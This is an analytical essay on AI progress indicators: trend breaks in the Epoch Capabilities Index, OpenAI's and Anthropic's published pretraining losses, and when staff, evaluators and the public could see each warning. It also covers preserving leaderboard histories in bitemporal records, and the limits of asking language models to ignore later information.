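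The September 2026 trend gives another reason to expect a longer delay. If growth doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the record after three months would be 3.5 points above the old trend line. Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record in June 2026 extended about five points above the trend line, so a single model 3.5 points above it would not have stood out.

On the real historical data, the detector narrowly failed to flag the 2024 acceleration. Ho and colleagues had set the threshold at a doubling, and the acceleration was estimated at 1.95 times. A threshold of 1.9 would have flagged it. With sparser data going back to 2019, the estimate fell to about 1.7 times and the estimated date of the break moved to the middle of 2024.

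### Is the bend real?

One objection is that Epoch AI looked for a break after seeing the data. A search that can place a break anywhere in a jagged series will usually find a date that improves the fit. The AIC and BIC calculations counted the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, which is a light penalty for choosing among 5,000 dates.

The best reply comes from models released since December, which could not have influenced that month's fit. Extended to 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 was released, December's bent line gives an ECI of about 163, and the straight line it outperformed gives about 157. Claude Fable 5's ECI in the September table is 162.5. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, was also much closer to the bent line. These results are strong evidence that the faster growth was more than a product of the search.

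The September account gives a value of about 162 for June 2026, almost the same as the April account, because an early bend in the trend and a later jump lead to similar values. More data from 2026 will keep confirming the faster growth but will do little to settle whether it began in April or September 2024.

The other main objection is that the bend may come from the tests rather than the models. METR's time horizons also accelerated in 2024, and Epoch AI's December method put that break in October, with growth 40% faster afterwards. This support is only partly independent, because both measures rely on tasks that a computer can mark automatically, and companies use such tasks to train their models. If training began to favour benchmark-like problems in 2024, both series would steepen even if other abilities improved no faster. The mathematics index in the April report also shares several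 benchmarks with the ECI, and METR's time horizons have since become one of the ECI's inputs.

A bias could create the bend only if it grew from about 2024 onwards, because a constant bias would raise old and new models alike. Ho and colleagues looked for this kind of bias by comparing benchmarks on which leading companies had reported scores with benchmarks on which they had not. Models appeared 0.12 raw units more capable on the first group, equal to between two and three months of progress at the average rate, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Selective reporting or training for particular benchmarks is therefore unlikely to have produced the whole acceleration. The comparison does not rule out a broader shift towards mathematics and programming, which would have raised scores on both groups.

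WeirdML is the best evidence for such a shift. It gives a model no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained for such tight limits. If progress on WeirdML stayed on a straight line, the acceleration was narrower than the ECI makes it seem. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

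## Measurements held privately or estimated years later

Anyone can recalculate the ECI from published benchmark scores, but AI companies hold other measurements that outsiders can't reproduce, such as how much compute a model took to train. Staff can read that figure as soon as a training run ends, while the public may wait months for a rough estimate and years for the real number, if it ever comes. The same series can therefore have a much later readable date outside the company than inside it.

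### Estimating training compute from outside

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Outsiders estimate it in two ways.

One way starts from the size of the model and the amount of text. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token (a word or part of a word), the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, the compute is

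$$C \approx 6ND$$

In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, $N$ counts only those in use. The other way starts from the hardware:

$$C \approx \text{chips} \times \text{top speed of a chip} \times \text{share of top speed achieved} \times \text{time}$$

OpenAI published none of these inputs when it released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. That July, the newsletter SemiAnalysis published figures that OpenAI did not confirm: 280 billion parameters in use per token, 13 trillion tokens, and about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days at roughly a third of their top speed. With these figures, both formulas give about $2.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. This agreement gives only limited support for the estimate, because both sets of inputs came from the same article.

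Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training compute was $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, with a 90% interval from $8.2 \times 10^{24}$ to $4.4 \times 10^{25}$. The top of that interval is more than five times the bottom. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, so the interval spans about a year of growth.

A database of such estimates usually sorts them by model release date. A chart drawn from it shows training compute passing $10^{25}$ operations in March 2023, when GPT-4 was released and outsiders could only guess at the inputs. The chart would show the same date for GPT-4 even if someone had entered the figure in April 2023, replaced it after the July article and corrected it again in 2026. Only the edit history or a dated copy of the database can show when the estimate first appeared.

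The threshold may also be newer than the model it is applied to. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that rules for large AI developers apply from $10^{25}$ operations. Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4 is above that threshold, but the uncertainty interval starts below it. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that GPT-4 exceeded the threshold is roughly 90%.

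A company's disclosure can also show that outsiders' estimates were wrong. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes him as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, some of them much less. Legislators in California and New York had chosen $10^{26}$ as the threshold for their AI safety laws. An outsider who had estimated $2 \times 10^{26}$ for one of those models would have recorded a false warning.

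McCandlish gave a limit for most models but no figure for any particular one. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the limit covers reinforcement learning as well as the earlier stages of training. Vladimir Nesov, who makes such estimates himself, replied that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since the limit applies only to "most" models. Outsiders still have to estimate each model separately, though they now have a better idea of whether their earlier estimates were too high or too low.

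The threshold may also stop being useful to insiders. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the same day's disclosures, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks training methods are improving so fast that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than $10^{26}$ operations in one run. A threshold of $10^{26}$ would then not alert anyone, inside or outside the company, to that developer's frontier models.

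### OpenAI's loss record

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. The usual measure of success is the loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came $i$-th, then over $n$ tokens

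$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

A lower log-perplexity is better. A model that gives two successive correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 25% has a log-perplexity of $(0.69 + 1.39)/2$, or 1.04.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, which the models have not seen in training.

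GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, had 0.761, and an unreleased model from that month had 0.732. The geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct token was about 37% for GPT-3.5 and about 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, in which Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to these figures, much as Epoch AI had done for its index. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on the fitting method.

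The first line averages over uneven progress. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the loss fell by about 0.08, which would take more than three and a half years at the line's rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The acceleration in 2026 therefore followed a long period of slow progress, which explains part of the sevenfold ratio.

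There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that it has little text for this test. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not account for GPT-4o splitting text into tokens differently from earlier OpenAI models. He also cites the researcher Toby Ord, who worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, partly because newer models train more on code and so would improve faster on a test made of code than on other text.

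Models that anyone can download provide some evidence against Ord's explanation. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 such models on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses were closely correlated, and the choice among them made little difference to his results. Testing on code therefore does not seem to distort the results much, though OpenAI's models may differ.

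### Who could have seen the bend, and when

OpenAI's staff were using this kind of measure long before the public saw it. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a conversation that OpenAI published in April 2025, quotes the team that trained the model of that name. In those notes a team member calls the company's internal code its best held-out test and says they joke that "a model is its monorepo loss". (A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.)

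The notes don't show which numbers staff saw. OpenAI describes the published values as results on its "current" main evaluation dataset, which suggests it used a different one before. It may have tested GPT-3.5 again on the current dataset years after the model's release, as METR did with GPT-2 in 2025. If so, the series is partly a reconstruction even for people inside OpenAI.

Release dates don't show when staff took the measurements either. Staff can measure loss as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning, safety tests and release. METR plotted the released models by release date. Raschka describes the dates on OpenAI's chart as release or evaluation dates, so the unreleased model's point probably lacks the delay before release that the other points include. METR left that model out of its fit, which avoids mixing evaluation dates with release dates.

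| Observer | What they could read | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | Loss on internal code, as a regular measure | By April 2025 | Documented in the team's own remarks |
| OpenAI staff | The first lower losses of 2026 | Before the models' releases in early 2026 | Inferred from the order of training |
| OpenAI staff | A loss of about 0.76 | Perhaps August or September 2026 | Inferred from an outsider's estimate of the training schedule |
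| Outside evaluators | OpenAI's losses | 22 November 2026 at the latest | Documented for that date; nothing shows earlier access |
| Public | The whole series and the bend | 22 November 2026 | Documented |

Staff could not have identified the bend in February, even with access to every loss. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Someone comparing released models in April 2026 would have seen OpenAI return to a level it had reached 14 months earlier. The steep part of the curve comes from later models. Staff probably had warning of it some months before the public, but less than the nine months from February to November.

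Staff may also have had other signals. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that AI companies probably measure the progress of their training methods every few months, and asks them to publish the results. This is an inference about the companies' habits and is not based on dated measurements.

Evaluators sometimes learn things the public doesn't. For its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, METR got answers from OpenAI to a list of questions about whether its measurements could be misleading. This gave METR private information, but it isn't evidence that METR saw a loss curve. METR's November 2026 analysis, by contrast, used figures OpenAI had just published.

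### Was the bend already public knowledge?

Some readers thought METR had presented as striking something people could already have worked out. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that the bend largely matches public information. According to gw, it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

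According to gw, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research that had accumulated in the meantime, and used computing power it could not exploit before. About five or six months separate Spud from the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra, which would leave time for a large training run of three or four months. gw does not claim this is certain, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and thinks METR should have included it.

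The first part of the story, the claim that OpenAI had not had a successful pretraining run, was public in time. People were already arguing about it in the Hacker News thread where nodja commented in December 2025. A reader who believed the claim, and later believed Brockman, had reason to expect a better base model in 2026.

That reader still could not have known the indicator's value, because nobody outside had a loss value for any of these models. Neither statement implies a particular size of improvement, let alone a rate sustained until November. gw also picked out Brockman's remark after seeing METR's chart, and companies often say that their next model brings together years of work.

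gw's explanation matters more for what to expect next. If OpenAI was catching up after two bad years, the fall should slow once it has used up the backlog. If AI is speeding up the research, the fall may continue. The unreleased November model fits either account, since its loss is only 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, a little over two months' progress at the new rate.

### Why capability scores don't show the same bend

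Other measures of AI ability don't accelerate in February 2026, as they might be expected to if base models began to improve several times as fast then. The acceleration that Epoch AI found came with the reasoning models of 2024, when OpenAI's loss was hardly changing.

On 5 December, METR published a note by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offering a possible explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, summarises it. Kinniment and colleagues suggest that ability depends on both how well the base model predicts text and how well the finished model uses a long output, for example to reason step by step. The ECI and METR's own capability index allow long outputs, so scores can rise because models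 use them better, even if the base model's text prediction does not improve. METR describes its notes as unfinished research with less review than its reports.

OpenAI's models give some support to the idea. These are their losses and their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, as 机器之心 reports them:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
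| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points in 11 months with almost no change in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.141, but the score rose more slowly, by 27 points in about 19 months. One would expect this slowdown if the gains came first from rapid improvement in reasoning and then from the better base models of 2026. The table can't confirm this explanation because it has no separate measure of how well the models use long outputs.

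Ivanov's work suggests that someone watching only the loss would have missed roughly half of the gains in capability. Among his 19 downloadable models, capability at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 ECI points a year, which is 52% of the rate at which the best downloadable models improved overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). He is unsure whether this carries over to the leading companies' models.

A combined trend can also hide what each company is doing. After METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, nostalgebraist (2024) wrote in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the 2024 acceleration in the ordinary ECI was OpenAI's and that Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025. Each company roughly doubled its pace once. By this account, outsiders did not need Anthropic's internal index to see its acceleration, and the acceleration's public readable date may be earlier than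 METR's assessment.

### Anthropic's unreleased models

On 4 December Anthropic published its own losses. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that companies rarely share this kind of data and that he was responding in kind to OpenAI. Anthropic uses a different test text, so its values can't be compared with OpenAI's. The record begins with Claude 1, from March 2023, at 0.313, and includes three models that Anthropic has not released:

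| Model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
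| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

(机器之心, which lists these values, dates Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic released it on 9 November.)

Suppose a score of 180 on the index counts as the warning. Anthropic had a model above that score in September, and the public could see this on 4 December, between two and three months later. An observer who counts only released models would still have had no warning by then, because Fable 5.2 scores just below 180.

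Whether Anthropic's loss also began falling faster depends partly on the unreleased models. The loss fell by about 0.025 a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Mythos Preview, which had a loss of 0.250 in April 2026. From there to Fable 5.2 it fell no faster, at about 0.022 a year. From there to the unreleased November model it fell by about 0.043 a year. These are rough figures, each calculated from a pair of models. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss had already been falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat.

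METR's investigators may have seen Anthropic's losses a month earlier. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who suspects that METR's unredacted assessment of the company contains them but says he has no private information. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws the chart from the public version with other trend lines and finds that the data also fit a jump with the Mythos models followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, compared with METR's estimate of about two. The evaluators had more information than the chart for choosing between these readings.

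### Whose decisions the warning can inform

A private signal should count towards lead time when the decision-maker can see it. For a company deciding whether to start its next training run, the internal date is the right one to use. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Whatever its reasons, Anthropic could take the September and November models into account, and the public date of 4 December was irrelevant to the decision.

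Legislators, customers and rival companies could not use those readings, so a lead time calculated for their decisions has to start from publication. Outside evaluators get readings later than staff but earlier than the public. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's, which could let them see readings almost as early as staff do. This access would help the public only if the evaluators may report what they see, or at least say that a threshold has been passed.

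It is reasonable to give private warnings full credit when judging what a company should have done, since the people who receive them are best placed to act. Doing so is risky when judging an indicator, because companies choose which private series to publish and when. A company has reason to publish a loss curve with a dramatic bend, but outsiders may never hear of a series that bent just as sharply before nothing happened. An indicator's private record can therefore look excellent simply because its false alarms were not published.

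Developers may distort a private series if it is used to set limits. Pachocki proposed that companies agree not to pass certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objected that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no downside, since customers don't pay for loss, for example by changing how it ends the training run. Values recorded before anyone proposed a limit may therefore be better evidence than later ones.

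Pachocki told outsiders in advance that he expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. If the loss of OpenAI's unreleased models keeps falling from 0.732 at the rate METR fitted, it will reach 0.70 in about early February 2027 and 0.68 in late March. OpenAI's staff will know when that happens, but outsiders will get the warning only if OpenAI publishes the figure before the capabilities arrive.

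## Keeping records that allow past readings to be recovered

A figure that was once public may be unavailable a few years later, because many trackers (websites that collect AI scores) show only current values and several have closed.

### What closed trackers left behind

In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, began collecting scores from AI research papers. The project, *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), covered image recognition, translation, Atari games and many other tasks, partly by merging earlier collections. Nobody has updated it since that year, but EFF has kept the page online, and the data are in a public code repository.

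Researchers often revise a paper after posting it, so today's copy may contain a score that its first readers never saw. Eckersley and Nasser, in *AI metrics*, asked contributors to find the first version of a paper that reported the result, use its date and cite that exact version. They admitted that they had not checked this carefully for roughly their first 100 entries, but later readers at least know to double-check any entry without a version number.

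Papers with Code was much larger. It linked papers to code and let anyone submit benchmark results. Facebook, now Meta, took it over in 2019 and closed it in July 2025. *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), published by Codesota, a small site intended to replace it, counts 9,327 benchmark leaderboards on Papers with Code at its peak.

Codesota reports that the Papers with Code data survive, and the *paperswithcode Archive* on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, includes the evaluation tables. But *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) lists historical benchmark tables among the things that nobody can fully recover. Both could be right if the surviving files contain only the site's last state. Papers with Code regenerated its download files every day at fixed web addresses, so each file probably replaced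 the one from the day before. Anyone who wants to know what a leaderboard looked like in March 2022 needs a copy that somebody saved that month.

Niels Rogge of Hugging Face is rebuilding the site with AI agents that extract scores from papers, and he checks the results himself. He has also put 60 database backups online in *paperswithcode-backups*, under the username nielsr. They probably come from the new site, and if they have different dates, they could serve as vintages of its data.

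Some operators took more care to preserve past results when they retired their leaderboards. Starting in 2023, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard tested over 11,000 models, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*. On 14 March 2025, burtenshaw announced its retirement, and the *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* still has the results from its first version. While the leaderboard was running, jimmy6DOF asked in *Historical Leaderboards* how to get its past values, which they had been copying and pasting until then. Staff eventually pointed to a public, versioned results dataset. The Allen Institute for AI announced in *Leaderboards* that it would stop accepting entries in mid-May 2025 but planned to keep past results visible.

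Past readings can be recovered from a versioned repository only while its history is intact. A Hugging Face employee combined the entire history of the repository for the Open LLM Leaderboard's blog into a single entry, which kept the latest files but erased the sequence of changes.

### Why a saved web page may have the wrong numbers

Web archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keep dated copies of pages, so they are the obvious place to look for a lost table. On many modern sites, though, a script in the page fetches the numbers from another address and draws the chart in the reader's browser. A conventional archiving program saves the page without running the script, so it may save the numbers on a different day or not at all.

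When someone opens the saved page later, the archive loads the copy of the data closest in date to the page, which may be older or newer than the page itself. Weigle, Nelson and colleagues studied this problem on CNN's front page in *Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (2023). Almost 15,000 saved copies from April 2015 to July 2016 combined a page with news that the archive had captured more than two days earlier or later. The largest gap was 90 days. In a sample of 600 copies from a ten-month period, 45 had the same top headline, which was outdated or premature for all but the one or few copies from the right day.

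Readers may notice an out-of-place news story, but a leaderboard with scores from three months later would look normal. At METR's recent doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon grows by about 60% in 90 days.

The script in an archived page may also fetch today's numbers from the live web, or find nothing and leave a blank, as *Adapting the Hypercube Model to Archive Deferred Representations and Their Descendants* (2016) describes. The result can change from one viewing to the next, so *The Disintegration Loops* (2026), from the web-archiving research group WS-DL, recommends sometimes archiving the archive's own display of a page.

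On METR's time-horizon page, the update log is ordinary text, but a script draws the chart and fills in the date of the last update. A copy of the text alone therefore includes the log but not the horizons. METR links to the raw data, and saving that file is much safer than saving the page. Where a site offers no data file, the next best option is an archiving tool that runs the page in a real browser, though this is much slower.

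Rerunning old models is a poor substitute for saving their scores. Companies withdraw models, which is one reason METR remeasured only 14 of 33 models for its 2026 version. Some companies also change a model without changing its name. Eckersley and Nasser faced a related problem with the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that had to change its questions every year. They suggested giving each year's questions to the best entrants from earlier years, which works only as long as those programs still run.

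When a model is no longer available, its saved answers are the most useful record to have. Hugging Face has kept detailed results for individual models on its retired leaderboard, so researchers may be able to regrade those models' answers with a corrected answer key. The new grade would show only how good the model was, so researchers would still need the old published score to show what observers saw.

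### Two times for every value

A tracker can solve most of these problems by storing two times with each value: the date it describes, and the period during which the tracker reported it. Database designers call such a table bitemporal, and ALFRED works this way for economic statistics. Here are three rows for METR's estimates of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025:

| Reference date | Time horizon | Reported from | Reported until | Test version | Reason for the row |
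|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Nov 2025 | 289 minutes | 19 Dec 2025 | 29 Jan 2026 | 1.0 | First estimate |
| 24 Nov 2025 | 320 minutes | 29 Jan 2026 | 3 Mar 2026 | 1.1 | New set of tasks |
| 24 Nov 2025 | about 294 minutes | 3 Mar 2026 | – | 1.1 | Fitting error corrected |

(The last value comes from METR's data file in October 2026, and the table assumes that it had not changed since March. METR still displays version 1.0 as well, so "reported" here means reported as the current estimate.)

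When an estimate changes, the tracker fills in the old row's end date and adds a new row, leaving the old value unedited. Each row applies from its start date up to, but not including, its end date, so exactly one row applies on the day of a change.

A query for the estimate METR was reporting on 15 February 2026 selects the row that starts on or before that day and ends after it, which gives 320 minutes. The same query for 25 December 2025 gives 289 minutes. For 1 December 2025 it gives nothing, because METR had not yet published an estimate for the model, which had been out for a week.

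The readable date is the earliest "reported from" date among the rows that pass the threshold. If the threshold is five hours, only the 320-minute estimate passes, so a warning from this model became readable on 29 January 2026. METR's correction removed the warning 33 days later, and someone who looks up the model today will not find it.

The last two rows have different values but the same test version because METR kept the number 1.1 when it corrected the fitting program. Identifying an estimate therefore requires both the version and the date.

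### What else to record

Each row needs some more information if later readers are to make sense of it:

- The source, with a saved copy, the date on which it was published and the date on which the tracker copied it. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, for example, lists a score from a leaderboard dated 28 October 2026 and gives 3 November as the date observed. Someone who relied on that site may have had the reading six days after people who followed the original leaderboard.
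- The test version, including the answer key and the grading program.
- The exact model version.
- The run settings, such as the computing power allowed per answer, the number of attempts and the software around the model. Differences of this kind may explain much of the gap between o3's scores of 25% and 10% on FrontierMath.
- The reason for any change. A new set of tasks and a corrected error can change a score by the same amount, but only the correction means that the old number was a mistake.
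- Who could see the value: staff, outside evaluators or everyone.

A record needs to identify the model version, because different versions can share a name. In April 2025, Meta had a version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta had customised this version to appeal to human voters, and Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Arena then added the version that people could download from Hugging Face. A record that gave the model only as "Llama 4 Maverick" would not have distinguished the two.

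Thresholds need their own table showing when each one was set and changed. Otherwise, a later reader may not notice that a definition, such as Anthropic's definition of dramatic acceleration, is newer than the data.

### Current practice

None of the main AI trackers offers quite this kind of record, though Arena comes close. This table compares three of them with Epidata, an archive of disease statistics run by the Delphi research group at Carnegie Mellon University:

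| Tracker | Old values | When each value became public | Looking up a past date |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Versions 1.0 and 1.1 | Dated log of updates | Possible by combining the log, announcements and data |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | In papers and saved tables | Not given with each value | Possible only if a copy survives |
| Arena | All published leaderboards since May 2023 | Publication date on each entry | Possible by filtering on that date |
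| Delphi's Epidata | Successive issues of each figure | Issue date on each value | Built into the service |

METR's *Evaluation reports*, a separate dated list, helps explain the doubtful 2025 dates in METR's log. Four of the log's 2025 entries have the same dates as reports on the same models. The GPT-5 entry is dated a day before its report, and the DeepSeek-R1 entry is dated a day after. METR may therefore have compiled part of the log from the reports. If so, the date of the DeepSeek-R1 entry, which is earlier than the time-horizon method, may show when METR reported on the model, and METR could have estimated the model's time horizon later.

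Epoch AI's explanation of its index does not mention an archive of past values, although new scores can change those values. The best substitutes for an archive are documents that stay fixed, such as the paper by Ho and colleagues.

Arena has released the entire history of its published leaderboards as one dataset. Users can choose either the latest scores or all of them. Outsiders can check parts of it against older copies. Hugging Face hosts Arena result files with dates such as 5 September and 2 October 2023 in their names. LMArena's *chatbot-arena-leaderboard* has a log with updates every few days in December 2024. mathewhe, in *LMSYS Chatbot Arena ELO Scores*, made a separate copy that updated daily, with date tags for anyone who needed a fixed version. (The 2023 files are in a format that depends on particular Python software, so they may become harder to open.)

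Epidata was built for data that change often, such as counts of cases and deaths, which health agencies revise for weeks as late reports arrive. It stores the date each figure describes and the date it was issued, so a researcher can request the data as they stood on, say, 1 December 2020. AI trackers could use the same method.

### Reconstructing a date when nobody kept an archive

For most AI indicators, the old tables are incomplete and a researcher has to work from whatever survives. The result should be an earliest and a latest possible readable date. One way to find them is as follows:

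1. Write down the observer, the indicator, the threshold and the rule about uncertainty before searching. Otherwise it is easy to choose the threshold that some surviving document happens to pass.
2. Look for saved web pages, and check when the archive captured the data as well as the page.
3. Search repository histories for the change that introduced the value. The date on a change comes from the contributor's computer and can be wrong, and a file may have been private when someone added it.
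4. Compare successive versions of papers to find the first one with the number.
5. Search dated posts, news reports and forecasts that quote the value. Cotra's forecast from January 2026, for example, put the longest time horizon then known at about five hours, which is good evidence of what a well-informed reader saw that month.
6. Take the earliest reliable document that shows a passing value. Its date is the latest possible readable date.
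7. Find the latest date by which the warning definitely could not yet have been read. This could be the date of a complete table with no passing value, or the day before the indicator was first published. If nobody could have seen an earlier warning, the readable date must come after it.

Copies on other websites can help recover past readings. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR, so an old copy of that page might contain an estimate that METR has since replaced. A copy can lag behind the original, so it is better evidence that a value was already public than that it was not yet public.

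Suppose someone wants to know when the public could first have seen a score above 155 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the table from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with 154.0. In a table from about May 2026, two models released on 5 February had scores above 155. If no other copies of the table survived, we could say only that the first such score appeared sometime between December and May.

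The interval should start in December, when GPT-5.2 Pro was released, rather than on 5 February, when those two models came out. GPT-5.2 Pro was at 154.2 in the May table, and its value has moved by almost a point since, so a January table, now overwritten, might have shown it above 155 for a few weeks. For an event on 1 December 2026, the real-time lead time is between about seven and twelve months. A copy of the table from 4 February with nothing above 155 would reduce the upper limit to about ten months, provided the earlier tables had nothing above 155 either.

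Reporting the whole interval is better than reporting only its midpoint. If the conclusion depends on whether the lead time was eight or eleven months, the surviving records can't show whether it is correct.

The research literature can also show what was available at a past date. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers on machine learning with networks of connected data. It then compared the results each paper gave for older methods with those already published in other papers. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one of these results was significantly worse than one already available. Some of the differences may come from tests that were not comparable, but the share is large enough to suggest that researchers often miss published results in their own field. Finding a value in the literature is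 therefore good evidence that it was available, but much weaker evidence that anyone was using it.

### Asking a language model to forget

Asking a language model what an informed person would have concluded in June 2024 is not a reliable substitute for keeping records, because an instruction to ignore later events does not remove them from what the model has learned.

In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested how well the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without internet access, could keep different dates apart. They used US economic statistics, for which the old vintages and release dates are known. For the recall tests, they asked the model for each quarterly figure ten times and averaged the answers.

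The model recalled unemployment and inflation fairly accurately back to the Second World War, but it missed many of the quarterly swings in output growth. Its GDP growth figures mixed the first release with later revisions, whether Crane and colleagues asked for the first figure or the fully revised one. They point out that a model's training text does not always make clear when it was written or which vintage of the data it refers to.

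They also found suggestive evidence that figures from later quarters influenced the model's answers, even when they had told it to ignore later information. This problem is separate from mixing vintages, because it would occur even if nobody ever revised the data.

The model often gave the correct release date for a government figure, but it was sometimes off by a few days. Changing the instructions to get fewer dates that were too late produced more that were too early. On a typical day, there was a good chance that the model labeled at least one major release as public before it had come out. Even if a model makes this error for each of ten figures only 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will be wrong about at least one of them on $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%, of days.

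An error of a few days makes little difference to a lead time of several months, but mixing estimates from different vintages can create or remove a warning. METR's estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 was 5.4 minutes in the first vintage and 3.5 minutes in the second. A model that averaged the two when asked for the first would report 4.45 minutes, which is below a five-minute threshold, although readers in 2025 had seen an estimate above it.

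Crane and colleagues describe a more obvious leak that Sarkar and Vafa found in 2024. GPT-4 sometimes mentioned Covid when asked to identify risks in companies' earnings calls from before the pandemic. Milder leaks are harder to detect because an accurate "forecast" may come from either later knowledge or real forecasting skill.

Newer models may recall dates and vintages better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But they may also recall the outcomes better, so better recall alone would not make them safe to use as evidence of what was knowable at the time.

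Training a model only on text from before the date in question is a more promising approach. Sarkar (2024) and He and colleagues (2025) built series of such models, each with a known cut-off. Crane and colleagues note that these are much smaller than commercial models and lack some of their abilities. An expert at the time might therefore have seen a warning that a small model fails to detect. The training text also needs reliable dates, since a web page from 2023 may contain edits made in 2025.

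Language models are much better at copying figures from a dated document than at remembering them. Ritzert gave six models the same table of 26 results, and every number they extracted was correct. But three of the models left out nine rows, apparently because they took them for minor variants. A missing row could be the one that passes the threshold, so a person should still check which results a model skipped.

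### Costs and secrecy

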